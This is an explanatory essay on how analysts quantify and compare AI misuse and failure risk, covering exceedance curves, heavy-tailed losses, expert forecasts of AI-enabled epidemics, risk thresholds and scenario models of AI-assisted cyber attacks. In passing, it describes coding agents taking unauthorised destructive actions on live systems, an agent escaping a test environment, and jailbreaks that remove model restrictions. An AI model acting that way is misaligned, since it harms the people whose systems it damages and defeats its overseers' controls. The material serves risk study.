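# How Analysts Locate Where AI Misuse and Failure Risk Concentrates

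## What it means for AI risk to concentrate

AI risk analysts try to estimate how often artificial intelligence leads to harm, how bad the harm is, and where it occurs. Most of the recent work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which people use through chatbots, coding agents and other products. The same model may help a pupil with algebra, edit a bank's software and draft ransom notes for a criminal. These uses carry very different risks, and no developer, insurer or regulator can watch them all equally closely, so analysts try to find where the risk is concentrated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, gives two uses for a risk assessment: ranking risks by priority and determining whether any of them crosses a threshold that requires action.

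Analysts compare deployment settings, each of which is a combination of a model, a user, the tools and permissions the model has, the target or task, and the safeguards around it. For example, a chatbot that answers an airline's customers is a different setting from the same model with write access to the airline's booking database. A developer's own tests and training runs also count, since an agent that gets out of a test environment can damage real systems before any customer uses it.

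This definition combines two sets of terms. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) is about AI systems that slip out of human control. It separates a system's capabilities and propensities from external factors: the deployment context (the use case and its environment), the affordances (the resources and opportunities through which the system can affect the world) and the permissions to use them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) deals mainly with cyber attacks and sorts its scenarios by actor, target and vector (the route of the attack).

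Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with the help of an AI system. Failure is harm from the system's own error or unauthorised action, which no user intended. Estimating the two takes different evidence, because attackers look for the weakest target and change methods when a safeguard works, whereas errors don't adapt in this way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, draws this contrast in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) by comparing AI with aviation, where risk managers deal mostly with unintentional failure.

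### Risk as a set of scenarios

A widely used definition of risk comes from two consultants who took many of their examples from nuclear power. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. The answers form triplets, and the risk is the whole set of them:

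R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Each s is a scenario, meaning a defined chain of events that leads from an actor or fault to a harm. Its probability is p, and the damage is x.

People often shorten the definition of risk to "probability times consequence". Kaplan and Garrick found this misleading and preferred "probability *and* consequence". A 10% yearly chance of losing $1 million and a 0.1% yearly chance of losing $100 million both average $100,000 a year, but a firm with $20 million in the bank could survive only the smaller loss. An analyst who sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities from the worst down gets an exceedance curve, which gives the probability of exceeding each size of loss in a given year.

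No list of scenarios is complete, and critics of the large American reactor safety study of the 1970s emphasized this. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding an "other" category for scenarios nobody had thought of. An analyst can estimate the probability of this category too, using the fact that no such scenario has happened so far. The longer the record without one, the lower the estimate. AI agents with access to live systems have a short record, so the estimate for them remains fairly high.

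Three more terms describe how the danger in a scenario leads to damage. A hazard is a source of potential harm. Exposure is the users, systems, money or lives the hazard can reach, and how much of each. Vulnerability is how easily they suffer damage. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* uses the same terms for floods and earthquakes, and they apply to AI fairly well. A model that can find and exploit software flaws is a hazard, and the machines within reach of the person using it are the exposure. If two hospitals have equally many machines online, but one can be back at work the next day because it tested its backups, that hospital is less vulnerable.

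Frequency is the number of events per year, and severity is the loss per event. Frequency multiplied by average severity gives the expected annual loss, which TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* measures in euros per year. Murray and colleagues add a third factor, the probability that a chain of events, once begun, runs to the end. Suppose (with invented figures) that coding agents at a group of firms begin a destructive action 500 times a year, that reviews and backups stop all but 4% of these, and that each of the rest costs $150,000. That makes 20 incidents and an expected loss of $3 million a year. If the safeguards let 8% through, the same number of destructive actions would produce an expected loss of $6 million.

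### Why a dangerous capability does not measure risk

In their safety frameworks, the published policies under which they decide whether a model is fit for release, developers tend to set thresholds for what a model can do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyber thresholds of several companies. In the version the paper examined, OpenAI's "High" level began where a model could automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or could automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Anthropic's threshold was the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks. Only Meta started from outcomes, such as the automated compromise of a fully patched corporate network, and worked back to the capabilities that would make them possible.

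The risk a model poses depends partly on the skill of the person using it. Amazon described a moderately skilled attacker and Microsoft described several skill levels, but Jackson and colleagues found that thresholds often don't specify the user's skill level. A model that can attack a hardened target when an expert uses it may not be able to do so for a novice, and a company that tests without experts can underestimate the risk.

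Murray and colleagues call capabilities "only the source of risk", which makes them a hazard rather than a risk. Kaplan and Garrick illustrate the difference with the ocean, a hazard that poses a great risk to someone crossing in a rowboat but a small one to a passenger on the *Queen Elizabeth*.

The same holds for a coding agent, which would get the same benchmark score in each of the following settings. Jackson and colleagues recount how, in early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used one to extort data from 17 organisations in a month, with ransom demands of up to $500,000. When a salaried programmer uses an equally capable agent in a throwaway copy of the code, a bad deletion takes a few minutes to fix, but the same deletion may cost $150,000 if the agent can write to the live database.

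*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. The limits in these older industries specify a harm and a denominator, the amount of use over which events are counted, whereas capability thresholds usually specify neither.

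Developers have reasons for basing their frameworks on capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum points out that frontier AI has no single use and that the frameworks must deal with capabilities that do not exist yet. AI also lacks the long record of component failures that nuclear engineers use to estimate failure rates. And developers can test a capability before release, when they can only guess who the users and targets will be. The frameworks do consider deployment settings, though late and mostly without numbers. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that a capability does not guarantee harm in the planned setting, and it describes a further threshold for deciding whether a model can be released once safeguards are in place. A capability threshold is sensible enough as a tripwire, because if everybody has access to a dangerous model, somebody will find a setting in which it does damage.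 It is much less useful for deciding which setting to guard first.

### Five senses of "concentrates"

Suppose an analyst has figures for three settings. The numbers below are invented. Setting A is a customer chat service, B is a fleet of coding agents with access to production systems (the agents with the 20 incidents), and C is an AI control system at an industrial plant.

| | A: customer chat | B: coding agents | C: control system |
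|---|---|---|---|
| Use per year | 100 million conversations | 50,000 tasks | one system, running all year |
| Incidents per year | 1,000 | 20 | 0.02 (a 2% chance of one) |
| Incidents per use | 1 in 100,000 conversations | 1 in 2,500 tasks | 1 in 50 system-years |
| Average loss per incident | $2,000 | $150,000 | $100 million |
| Expected annual loss | $2 million | $3 million | $2 million |

If "concentrates" means the most incidents, risk concentrates in A, which has 50 times as many as B. A manager staffing a complaints desk needs this count. The count also shapes public impressions, since an incident database for these settings would consist almost entirely of chat incidents.

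B has a higher incident rate per use than A, with one incident in 2,500 tasks, or 40 times A's rate. That comparison suits a firm deciding whether to give an agent one more job, but it depends on the choice of denominator, because a conversation and a coding task are not the same amount of use. If a conversation lasts three minutes and a task two hours, A and B both have one incident per 5,000 hours. C has no natural count of tasks, so the analyst has to measure its use by time.

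B also has the largest expected annual loss, at $3 million compared with $2 million each for A and C. An insurer would start with this figure when setting a premium. But B's lead is small, and few analysts could tell a 2% yearly chance from a 4% one for an event that has never happened. If C's yearly chance were 3% instead of 2%, its expected loss would equal B's, and at 4% it would be $1 million higher.

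C has the largest rare loss. B would need more than 330 average incidents in a year, instead of 20, to lose $50 million, whereas any single incident in C costs more than that. In 49 years out of 50, on average, C loses nothing and looks like the safest of the three. But the plant's owner must stay solvent in the year C fails, and so should give C more weight than its expected loss alone would justify.

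The remaining sense of concentration is the most losses from one shared cause, which no row of the table measures. If a single faulty model update caused 15 of B's 20 incidents, B's count, rate and expected loss would stay the same, but the 15 losses would arrive together. If A runs on the same model, some of its losses may arrive in the same week. Expected losses for the three settings add up to $7 million whether or not they share a cause. The chance of a very bad year does depend on shared causes, so to estimate it an analyst has to know which settings rely on which model.

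Some misuse would happen without AI, so analysts estimate a baseline, which is the risk of a scenario when AI gives no meaningful help, and the uplift, which is the change that access to AI brings. If three quarters of the losses in A came from frauds that would have succeeded anyway, the uplift there would be only $500,000 a year. The choice of baseline can change the result. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers variously compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. If each new model is only required to be little worse than the last one, total risk can rise substantially even though no single increase looks large.

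### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

Kaplan and Garrick describe a man who didn't know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If asked whether reaching inside was risky, he would have said of course not. They concluded that risk is relative to what the observer knows, which makes a figure such as C's 2% harder to interpret than it looks.

An estimate that a plant has a 2% chance of an accident each year may describe chance variation or a lack of knowledge. In the first case, the plant has an accident in 2% of years on average, and no further study of it will show which years those will be. In the second, the true rate could be much lower or much higher, and 2% is the middle of what an expert believes. Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. One can then state a probability *about* a frequency, as when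 somebody predicts what share of 10,000 coin tosses will come up heads.

The difference hardly matters for one plant in one year, but it does for many plants. Suppose 50 plants each have a control system like C, with a known 2% chance of an accident, and the accidents are independent. The chance of a year with no accidents is 36%, and the chance of three or more is about 8%. Now suppose the experts cannot say whether the true figure, the same for all 50, is 0.1% or 3.9%, and think both equally likely. The average is still 2%, and the expected number of accidents is still one a year. But the chance of a year with none rises to 54%, and the chance of three or more nearly doubles, to 15%. This is because if the experts have the rate wrong for one plant, they have it wrong for all of them, which has an effect rather like that of a shared cause.

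Evidence can reduce ignorance, but it does so slowly for rare events. If an analyst initially considers annual risks of 0.1% and 3.9% equally likely at one plant, ten years without an incident should raise the probability of the lower figure to about 60%. The analyst's estimate of the risk for the next year then falls from 2% to 1.6%.

Both kinds of uncertainty go into AI risk modellers' estimates. Murray and colleagues ask experts for ranges, fit probability distributions to them, and draw from those distributions many times to produce estimates such as an X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damages. A wide spread in the results may mean that damages really do vary from year to year, in which case it makes sense to hold reserves or buy insurance. It may also mean that the experts don't know how often attacks succeed, in which case funding research into the success rate could change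 the ranking of the settings.

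## How often losses exceed a given size

Settings B (the coding agents) and C (the plant control system) have similar expected annual losses, but B has 20 incidents a year that average $150,000, while C has a 2% yearly chance of losing about $100 million. An exceedance curve shows this difference by giving the yearly probability of a loss larger than x for every size x.

Insurers use these curves for hurricanes and earthquakes. Verisk, a company that sells catastrophe models, simulates many possible events, works out the damage each would do to the insured property, and calculates the curve from the results. A short formula is enough for B and C.

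### From a rate to a yearly probability

To estimate how often losses exceed a given size x, the analyst multiplies the number of events per year, λ (lambda), by the share of events that cost more than x, S(x). The product, λS(x), is the expected number of events above x per year. If there are 20 events a year and 5% of them cost more than x, then one such event happens per year on average, though some years will have two or three and others none.

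To find the chance of a year with none, divide the year into n intervals, so short that two events almost never fall into the same one. Each interval has a chance of λS(x)/n of containing an event above x, so the chance that all n intervals pass without one is (1 − λS(x)/n)ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches exp(−λS(x)), where exp is the exponential function. Subtracting from one gives

P(at least one event above x in a year) = 1 − exp(−λS(x))

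With one expected event per year, the chance of at least one is 63%. For rare events the rate and the probability are almost equal, so C's rate of 0.02 gives a probability of 1.98%. For frequent events they differ widely. The documentation of aggregate, a software package for insurance calculations, uses the example of 12 events a year, where the chance of a year without any is about six in a million. A yearly probability that close to 100% isn't much use, so the analyst does better to report the rate.

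The formula assumes that events happen independently and at a constant rate, so the analyst has to decide what counts as one event. Suppose one faulty model update causes 15 average incidents in B. An analyst who counts each incident separately records 15 losses of $150,000, none of which reaches $1 million, but one who counts the update as the event records a single loss of $2.25 million.

Engineers and insurers often express the same information as a return period, the average time between events above a given size. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), a paper for actuaries, gives an example in which the yearly probability is 0.3% for a Category 5 hurricane, 0.6% for Category 4 and 1.1% for Category 3. The chance of at least one hurricane of Category 3 or stronger in a year is therefore 1 − (0.997 × 0.994 × 0.989), or 1.99%. Dividing one by this probability gives a return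 period of 50 years. Others divide one by the average number of events per year instead, but the results are about the same for intervals longer than ten years, according to xrain.info, a site on rainfall statistics.

C's accident also has a return period of 50 years. It could still happen in any year, though people easily take this figure to mean that the plant is safe for the next few decades. USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains that a house in the 100-year floodplain has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. For C, the chance of at least one accident in 30 years is 45%.

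### Where the two curves cross

B's incidents vary in cost, so the analyst has to choose a distribution for them. The Pareto distribution is a common choice when most losses are small and a few are enormous. It has a minimum loss m and an exponent α (alpha), and for any x above the minimum

S(x) = (m/x)^α

A Pareto distribution with a minimum loss m of $50,000 and an exponent α of 1.5 has a mean of αm/(α − 1), or $150,000, as required. Under this distribution, losses above $1 million are about 32 times as common as losses above $10 million, because 10 to the power 1.5 is about 32.

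The share of B's incidents that cost more than $1 million is (50,000/1,000,000)^1.5, or about 1.1%. With 20 incidents a year, B averages 0.22 such losses a year and has a 20% chance of at least one. C's accidents all cost more than $50 million, so its curve stays flat at 2% up to that size. The table also has a column for B with a lower exponent.

| Chance per year of a loss above | B, exponent 1.5 | B, exponent 1.2 | C |
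|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 2% |
| $1 million | 20% | 42% | 2% |
| $5 million | 2% | 7.7% | 2% |
| $10 million | 0.7% | 3.4% | 2% |
| $50 million | 0.06% | 0.5% | 2% |

With the exponent at 1.5, the curves cross at $5 million, so which setting is riskier depends on how large a loss a firm can absorb. B is the greater risk for a firm that could not survive a $2 million loss, because it is nearly four times as likely as C to cause one. If a firm could absorb losses up to $20 million, C is the greater risk, because it is about eight times as likely as B to cause a loss above that amount.

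These figures are for the largest single loss in a year, and actuaries call their curve the occurrence exceedance probability. The aggregate exceedance probability is for the total of all losses in the year. For C the two are almost the same, because the plant hardly ever has two accidents in one year. But 20 incidents at the minimum of $50,000 add up to $1 million, so B's total passes $1 million in nearly every year, although a single loss that large occurs in only one year in five. At $10 million the two curves are closer (a little over 1% for the total, 0.7% for a single loss), because a year that bad usually includes one very large incident. A manager who pays for all incidents out of one annual budget needs the aggregate curve. The occurrence curve is more useful for deciding how large an incident an insurance policy should cover.

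### How much depends on the tail

The exponent of 1.5 was an assumption. If it is 1.2 instead, B's chance of a loss above $10 million rises from 0.7% to 3.4%, overtaking C's, and the crossing point moves from $5 million to about $16 million.

Lowering the exponent also doubles B's average loss, to $300,000, if the minimum stays at $50,000. An analyst confident of the $150,000 average could halve the minimum to preserve it. B's chance of exceeding $10 million would then be 1.5%, and C would stay ahead. So the number of incidents and their average cost, often all that an organisation publishes, don't determine how likely very large losses are.

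In heavy-tailed distributions like this one, the probability of a loss falls slowly as its size grows, so a few incidents can account for much of the total. At an exponent of 1.2 (with the minimum at $50,000), incidents above $10 million make up 35% of B's expected loss, though they occur only once every 29 years on average. A manager who averaged the last ten years of losses would probably have none of these incidents in the data and would greatly underestimate B's expected loss.

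The manager could estimate the exponent from the losses so far, but the estimate would be imprecise. The standard estimate is the number of losses, n, divided by the sum of ln(xᵢ/m) over all of them, and its standard error is roughly α/√n. Two years of B's incidents give 40 losses, so if the true exponent is 1.5, the standard error is 0.24 and the estimate could easily fall anywhere between 1.0 and 2.0. The manager would need about 100 losses, or five years of incidents, to reduce two standard errors to 0.3, the difference between 1.5 and 1.2.

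Even that is optimistic, because it assumes the same exponent for the smallest losses and the largest. Deletions that somebody reverses in an afternoon might follow a different pattern from those that bring down a company. If we can use only losses above $500,000 to estimate the tail, B produces about 0.63 of them a year (at an exponent of 1.5), and collecting 100 would take 158 years.

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem. It lets the analyst model the large losses without assuming anything about the shape of the rest. Hydrologists select the data in two ways, which xrain.info describes for rainfall: they take the largest event of each year, or every event above a chosen threshold. For the second method, the central result is that, for a very wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold u come to follow one family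 of curves:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here X is the loss, y is the amount above the threshold, σ (sigma) sets the scale and ξ (xi) sets how heavy the tail is. For a Pareto distribution ξ is 1/α, so B's two exponents correspond to ξ values of 0.67 and 0.83. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible loss.

The formula gives the analyst a principled way to extend the curve past the largest loss on record, but ξ still has to be estimated from data. A high threshold leaves only a handful of losses to estimate it from, and the formula may fit badly if the threshold is lowered to include more. The method also assumes that future losses will come from the same process as past ones. That is a reasonable approximation for many rivers but a poor one for coding agents, which get a new model every few months and often new permissions as well.

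The size of rare events is hard to estimate even for rivers. USGS gives a 90% range of 20.6 to 22.85 for the water level of the 100-year flood on the Big Piney River.

For AI systems more capable than today's, there is no loss data to fit, so modellers ask experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared estimates from human experts with those from language models simulating experts, using a model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The humans' estimates of total risk became more heavy-tailed as the assumed AI capabilities increased, which makes sense because nobody has observed the higher capability levels. The language models' estimates showed no clear pattern like this and clustered more closely around the median, so an analyst who used them in place of human estimates could underestimate how often extreme losses occur.

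### A forecast for epidemics

The best-known estimate of this form for AI concerns epidemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 superforecasters, how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028. Superforecasters are generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

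The respondents first gave a probability with no conditions. They then gave probabilities for 13 scenarios in which language models had reached some capability by early 2026, and for cases in which governments and companies had introduced safeguards.

| Condition | Median expert, chance per year | Return period |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | about 330 years |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 67 years |
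| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% | 80 years |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 250 years |

The safeguards in the last row are a law that makes sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen customers and orders, and measures by AI companies against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). The superforecasters and the experts gave similar answers to the capability questions.

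The institute's 0.3% baseline includes whatever help the respondents expected AI to provide by 2028, so it is not an estimate of the risk without AI. They probably didn't expect much help, since most thought the capabilities in the questions would arrive between 2030 and 2040. A world in which AI passes the virology test early may also differ in other ways from one in which it doesn't. A conditional forecast includes those differences, so the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is not purely uplift.

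Soon after the survey, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the team of top virologists on the test. The experts' earlier answers implied that their forecast should then rise to 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed a new panel later in 2025, the median forecast was still 0.3%, even though the event was now defined more broadly, as a deliberate or accidental release causing an outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The panels had different members, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, but it does suggest that forecasters may give a test result more weight when it is hypothetical than after it has happened.

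*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports on this second panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The panel was meant to show how a laboratory experiment would affect its members' forecasts. The nonprofit Active Site had randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The novices had eight weeks to complete three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus.

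In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2% in the language-model group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had predicted 12% and 27%. The superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and the virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. METR (2026) notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, which was a reason to expect the models to help a great deal.

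Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters saw the experiment's results and answered again. Their median forecast for the outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. This change is small for such a surprising result, but it may be sensible, because the experiment tested novices with models from summer 2025, while the forecast was about anyone in 2028, with whatever models exist by then.

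The panel also considered what a repeat of the experiment might find. If 25% of the language-model group succeeded but only 5% of the internet group did, the median forecast rose to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it was 1.3%, close to the 1.25% the first panel gave for AI enabling half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The tasks differ, but the agreement is some reason to think these forecasts aren't arbitrary.

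The forecasters disagreed widely around these medians. In the first round of the second survey, a quarter of them put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed in the second round, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers and the results of the experiment, so the narrowing is weak evidence that their estimates had become more accurate.

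Each forecast also gives only one point on an exceedance curve, the chance of more than 100,000 deaths. An epidemic that passes this mark might kill 150,000 people or 50 million. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to estimate the size as well. It assumes that AI lets an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering synthesise pathogens as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan attacks. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the report equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing the deaths by the increase in probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. (GovAI's summary of the report gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 deaths, which works out to 2 million per epidemic.) The first panel's rise from 0.3% to 1.5% would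 mean about 17,000 additional expected deaths a year if each epidemic killed 1.4 million people, but only 1,200 if each killed just over 100,000.

The evidence is even weaker for the largest losses. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over the years, this is about 0.02% a year, which multiplied by the world's population comes to more than a million expected deaths a year. The paper calls such estimates initial guesses, but any ranking of AI risks by expected deaths depends heavily on them.

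### Limits on frequency and severity

Regulators in some industries limit how often harm of a given size may occur. American aviation regulators, for example, set a limit for a single severity, allowing one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. A fleet that flies 10 million hours a year would stay within that limit if it averaged one such failure per century.

Other regulators set limits for several sizes of accident on an F/N diagram. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The result is an exceedance curve for deaths. Regulators often set two limits, with risk above the upper one considered intolerable and risk below the lower one broadly acceptable. Between them, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further measures is "grossly disproportionate" to the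 benefit.

The limits vary enormously. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of limits on the yearly frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, one in 10,000 was unacceptable and one in a million was acceptable. The Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels were 100,000 times stricter, at one in a billion and one in 100 billion. Scope may explain some of the difference, since a limit for one tunnel should be stricter than a limit for a whole transport system. American regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, about the sum of the three.

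Suppose a regulator allowed each of the invented settings a 10% yearly chance of a loss above $1 million and a 1% chance of a loss above $10 million. B has a 20% chance of exceeding $1 million and a 0.7% chance of exceeding $10 million, so it would fail only the first limit. C has a 2% chance of exceeding either amount, so it would fail only the second. If the regulator instead limited expected annual loss to $2.5 million, only B would exceed the limit, at $3 million. But if B's exponent is really 1.2, B would fail the limits at both $1 million and $10 million, and its owner may have no way of knowing.

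Under the limits Koessler and colleagues propose for AI, a model must not add more than Y percentage points to the chance of criminals causing X amount of economic damage. They prefer percentage points to relative increases because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is much worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A common unit would also let a company compare cyber risks with biological ones, which it can't do with capability thresholds. And a company that commits to a number in advance will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

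*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with specified mitigations for each tier. The proposal is based on a meeting of experts in Oxford. In its example, a system with an 85% chance of relatively insignificant harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable, but one where those chances are 95% and 5% might not be.

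The main objection is that the estimates are too weak to support a binding limit. There are few past incidents to learn from, nobody understands very well why AI systems fail, and knowledge is split between companies, which know about capabilities, and governments, which know about attackers. If a regulator had set the limit at 0.1% a year, at least a quarter of the second panel in the epidemic forecasts would have put the risk well below it, and more than half would have put it above. The disagreement is even larger for more extreme harms. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the middle 90% of answers from 1,321 AI researchers ran from 0% to 70%. The language models' answers in the same study varied much less, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%, but models trained on much the same text could easily share the same mistake.

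A limit may also make the estimates worse. A company that can't release its model if the estimated risk is above the limit has a reason to choose assumptions that keep the estimate below it. The uncertainty is so large that the company may be able to do this without being dishonest.

Koessler and colleagues accept most of this, but reply that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, even if it never writes that level down. Capability thresholds don't avoid the problem, because setting one means deciding how capable is too capable, and there is little basis for that decision without a risk estimate. They therefore recommend using risk limits mainly to help set the capability thresholds, then relying on those thresholds to decide whether to release a model. To limit bias in the estimates, they suggest checks by regulators and outside assessors. They also suggest giving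 each assessor only one step of a scenario to estimate, which makes it harder to steer the total.

The epidemic study shows how this might work. Suppose society will accept an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points in the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. On the median expert's figures, a model that enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza adds 0.95 points, which exceeds the limit, so that capability becomes a threshold. With the safeguards, the increase falls to 0.1 points and the company may release the model. The company can provide the protection against jailbreaks itself, but the safeguards also include a law on DNA screening, so whether it may release the model depends partly on a legislature.

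The reply seems a sound argument against giving up on estimates, but it gives little support to a strict numerical limit on the rarest harms. Caputo and colleagues think quantitative tiers are most promising for cyber attacks, where there is already a baseline, organisations report incidents, and small losses will probably appear before large ones. For loss of control, the possible outcomes vary so much that the error bars may be unacceptably large. In such cases, they would have risk managers write out representative scenarios and assign tiers according to how much of a scenario had already happened.

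## Scenario models and expert estimates

When loss data is too sparse to fit an exceedance curve, some modellers divide an attack into parts, estimate each part and multiply the results. The parts can be easier to estimate than the whole because some have records that predate AI. For example, security firms publish figures on the number of ransomware groups and how much their victims pay.

In December 2025, SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published one of the first detailed models of this kind in two papers. One, by Murray and colleagues, describes the method, and the other, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies it to nine kinds of cyber attack. The nine models cover only misuse. SaferAI thinks the method could also work for loss of control, although the comparison with a world without AI makes little sense there.

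### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems. Such a list is easy to start but soon becomes too long to use. Murray and colleagues take the actor, target and vector of each scenario from existing lists. Their actors come from a five-level scale by the research institute RAND. The lowest level, OC1, is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. OC3 is a group of about ten professionals with up to $1 million, and OC5 is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

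Crossing the three lists gives 560 combinations. Estimating a single scenario can take experts a month of part-time work, so SaferAI had to drop nearly all of them. It favoured attacks that were common in the past and excluded unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking a power grid. It also kept only scenarios where AI was likely to help the attacker noticeably, and it removed near-duplicates. This left nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a state's best hackers. In two pairs, the scenarios differ mainly in the size of the target, to test whether AI lets attackers move on to larger victims.

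The rule about past prevalence favors common attacks, which leave records from which analysts can estimate a baseline. But some attacks were rare because they were too difficult or laborious without AI, and these may be the ones that AI changes most. Experts have suggested, for instance, that an AI agent might attack autonomous vehicles with an AI-driven worm, a self-spreading program. Nothing like this is among the nine. Murray and colleagues admit the bias but think it may be justified for a forecast of the next 12 months, when novel attacks will probably make up only a small part of the risk. That seems reasonable for estimating expected losses, but less so for estimating the largest losses, since a single new kind of attack could cost more than years of ordinary fraud.

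Including such attacks would also leave the analyst with no past number to adjust. SaferAI's example is unskilled hackers who attack the control systems of a uranium plant. Presumably none do this today, and any multiple of zero is zero, so the analyst would have to invent the number of future attackers.

SaferAI chose scenarios in which it expected AI to help, so finding uplift in most of them is only weak evidence that AI helps with most cyber attacks.

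### Multiplying the parts

For each scenario, SaferAI calculates

expected annual loss = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

Separating actors from attempts is useful because AI may let new groups enter the business or let existing groups work faster, and the police would respond differently to each.

The probability of success is itself a product. SaferAI divides each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker objectives such as initial access (getting into a network) and lateral movement (getting from one machine to others). It includes a step only if failing at it would defeat the whole attack. The attacker must therefore succeed at all n steps, and

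P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

where P(s₂ | s₁) is the probability of succeeding at step 2, given success at step 1. The condition matters a great deal. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at any step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each of two steps is 50%, and multiplying these averages gives 25%. But the skilled attackers complete both steps 81% of the time and the others 1% of the time, so the true figure is 41%. Most of those who reach the second step are skilled, and their success rate there is 82%, which is the number the formula needs.

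The following example uses invented numbers and only three steps.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Initial access | 60% | 70% | 1.17 |
| Lateral movement, given access | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Victim pays, given the first two steps | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $550,000 | 1.1 |
| Expected annual loss | $60 million | $138.6 million | 2.31 |

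Without AI, 1,000 attempts a year succeed 12% of the time, for 120 successes. With AI, 1,500 attempts succeed 16.8% of the time, for 252 successes. No underlying factor rises by more than 25%, yet the expected loss rises by $78.6 million a year, to 2.31 times its level without AI.

To find which factors contribute most to the uplift, SaferAI uses Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. In a model that only multiplies its factors together, each factor's share is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of the total ratio. In the example, the higher probability of success accounts for 40% of the uplift, the extra attempts per group for 27%, the extra groups for 22% and the greater damage for 11%.

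SaferAI's own baselines come from police reports, security companies and the press. Its scenario of ransomware against small firms shows how much they depend on judgement. The modellers assumed that three large ransomware services each have 150 affiliates, the criminals who rent the software, and that five smaller services have 50 each. They counted roughly a third of these 700 affiliates as OC3-level groups, rounded to 200. Of these, 40% attack firms of the right size, 40% of those both encrypt and steal data, and 29% of those get in by the route the scenario specifies. That leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of one to 40.

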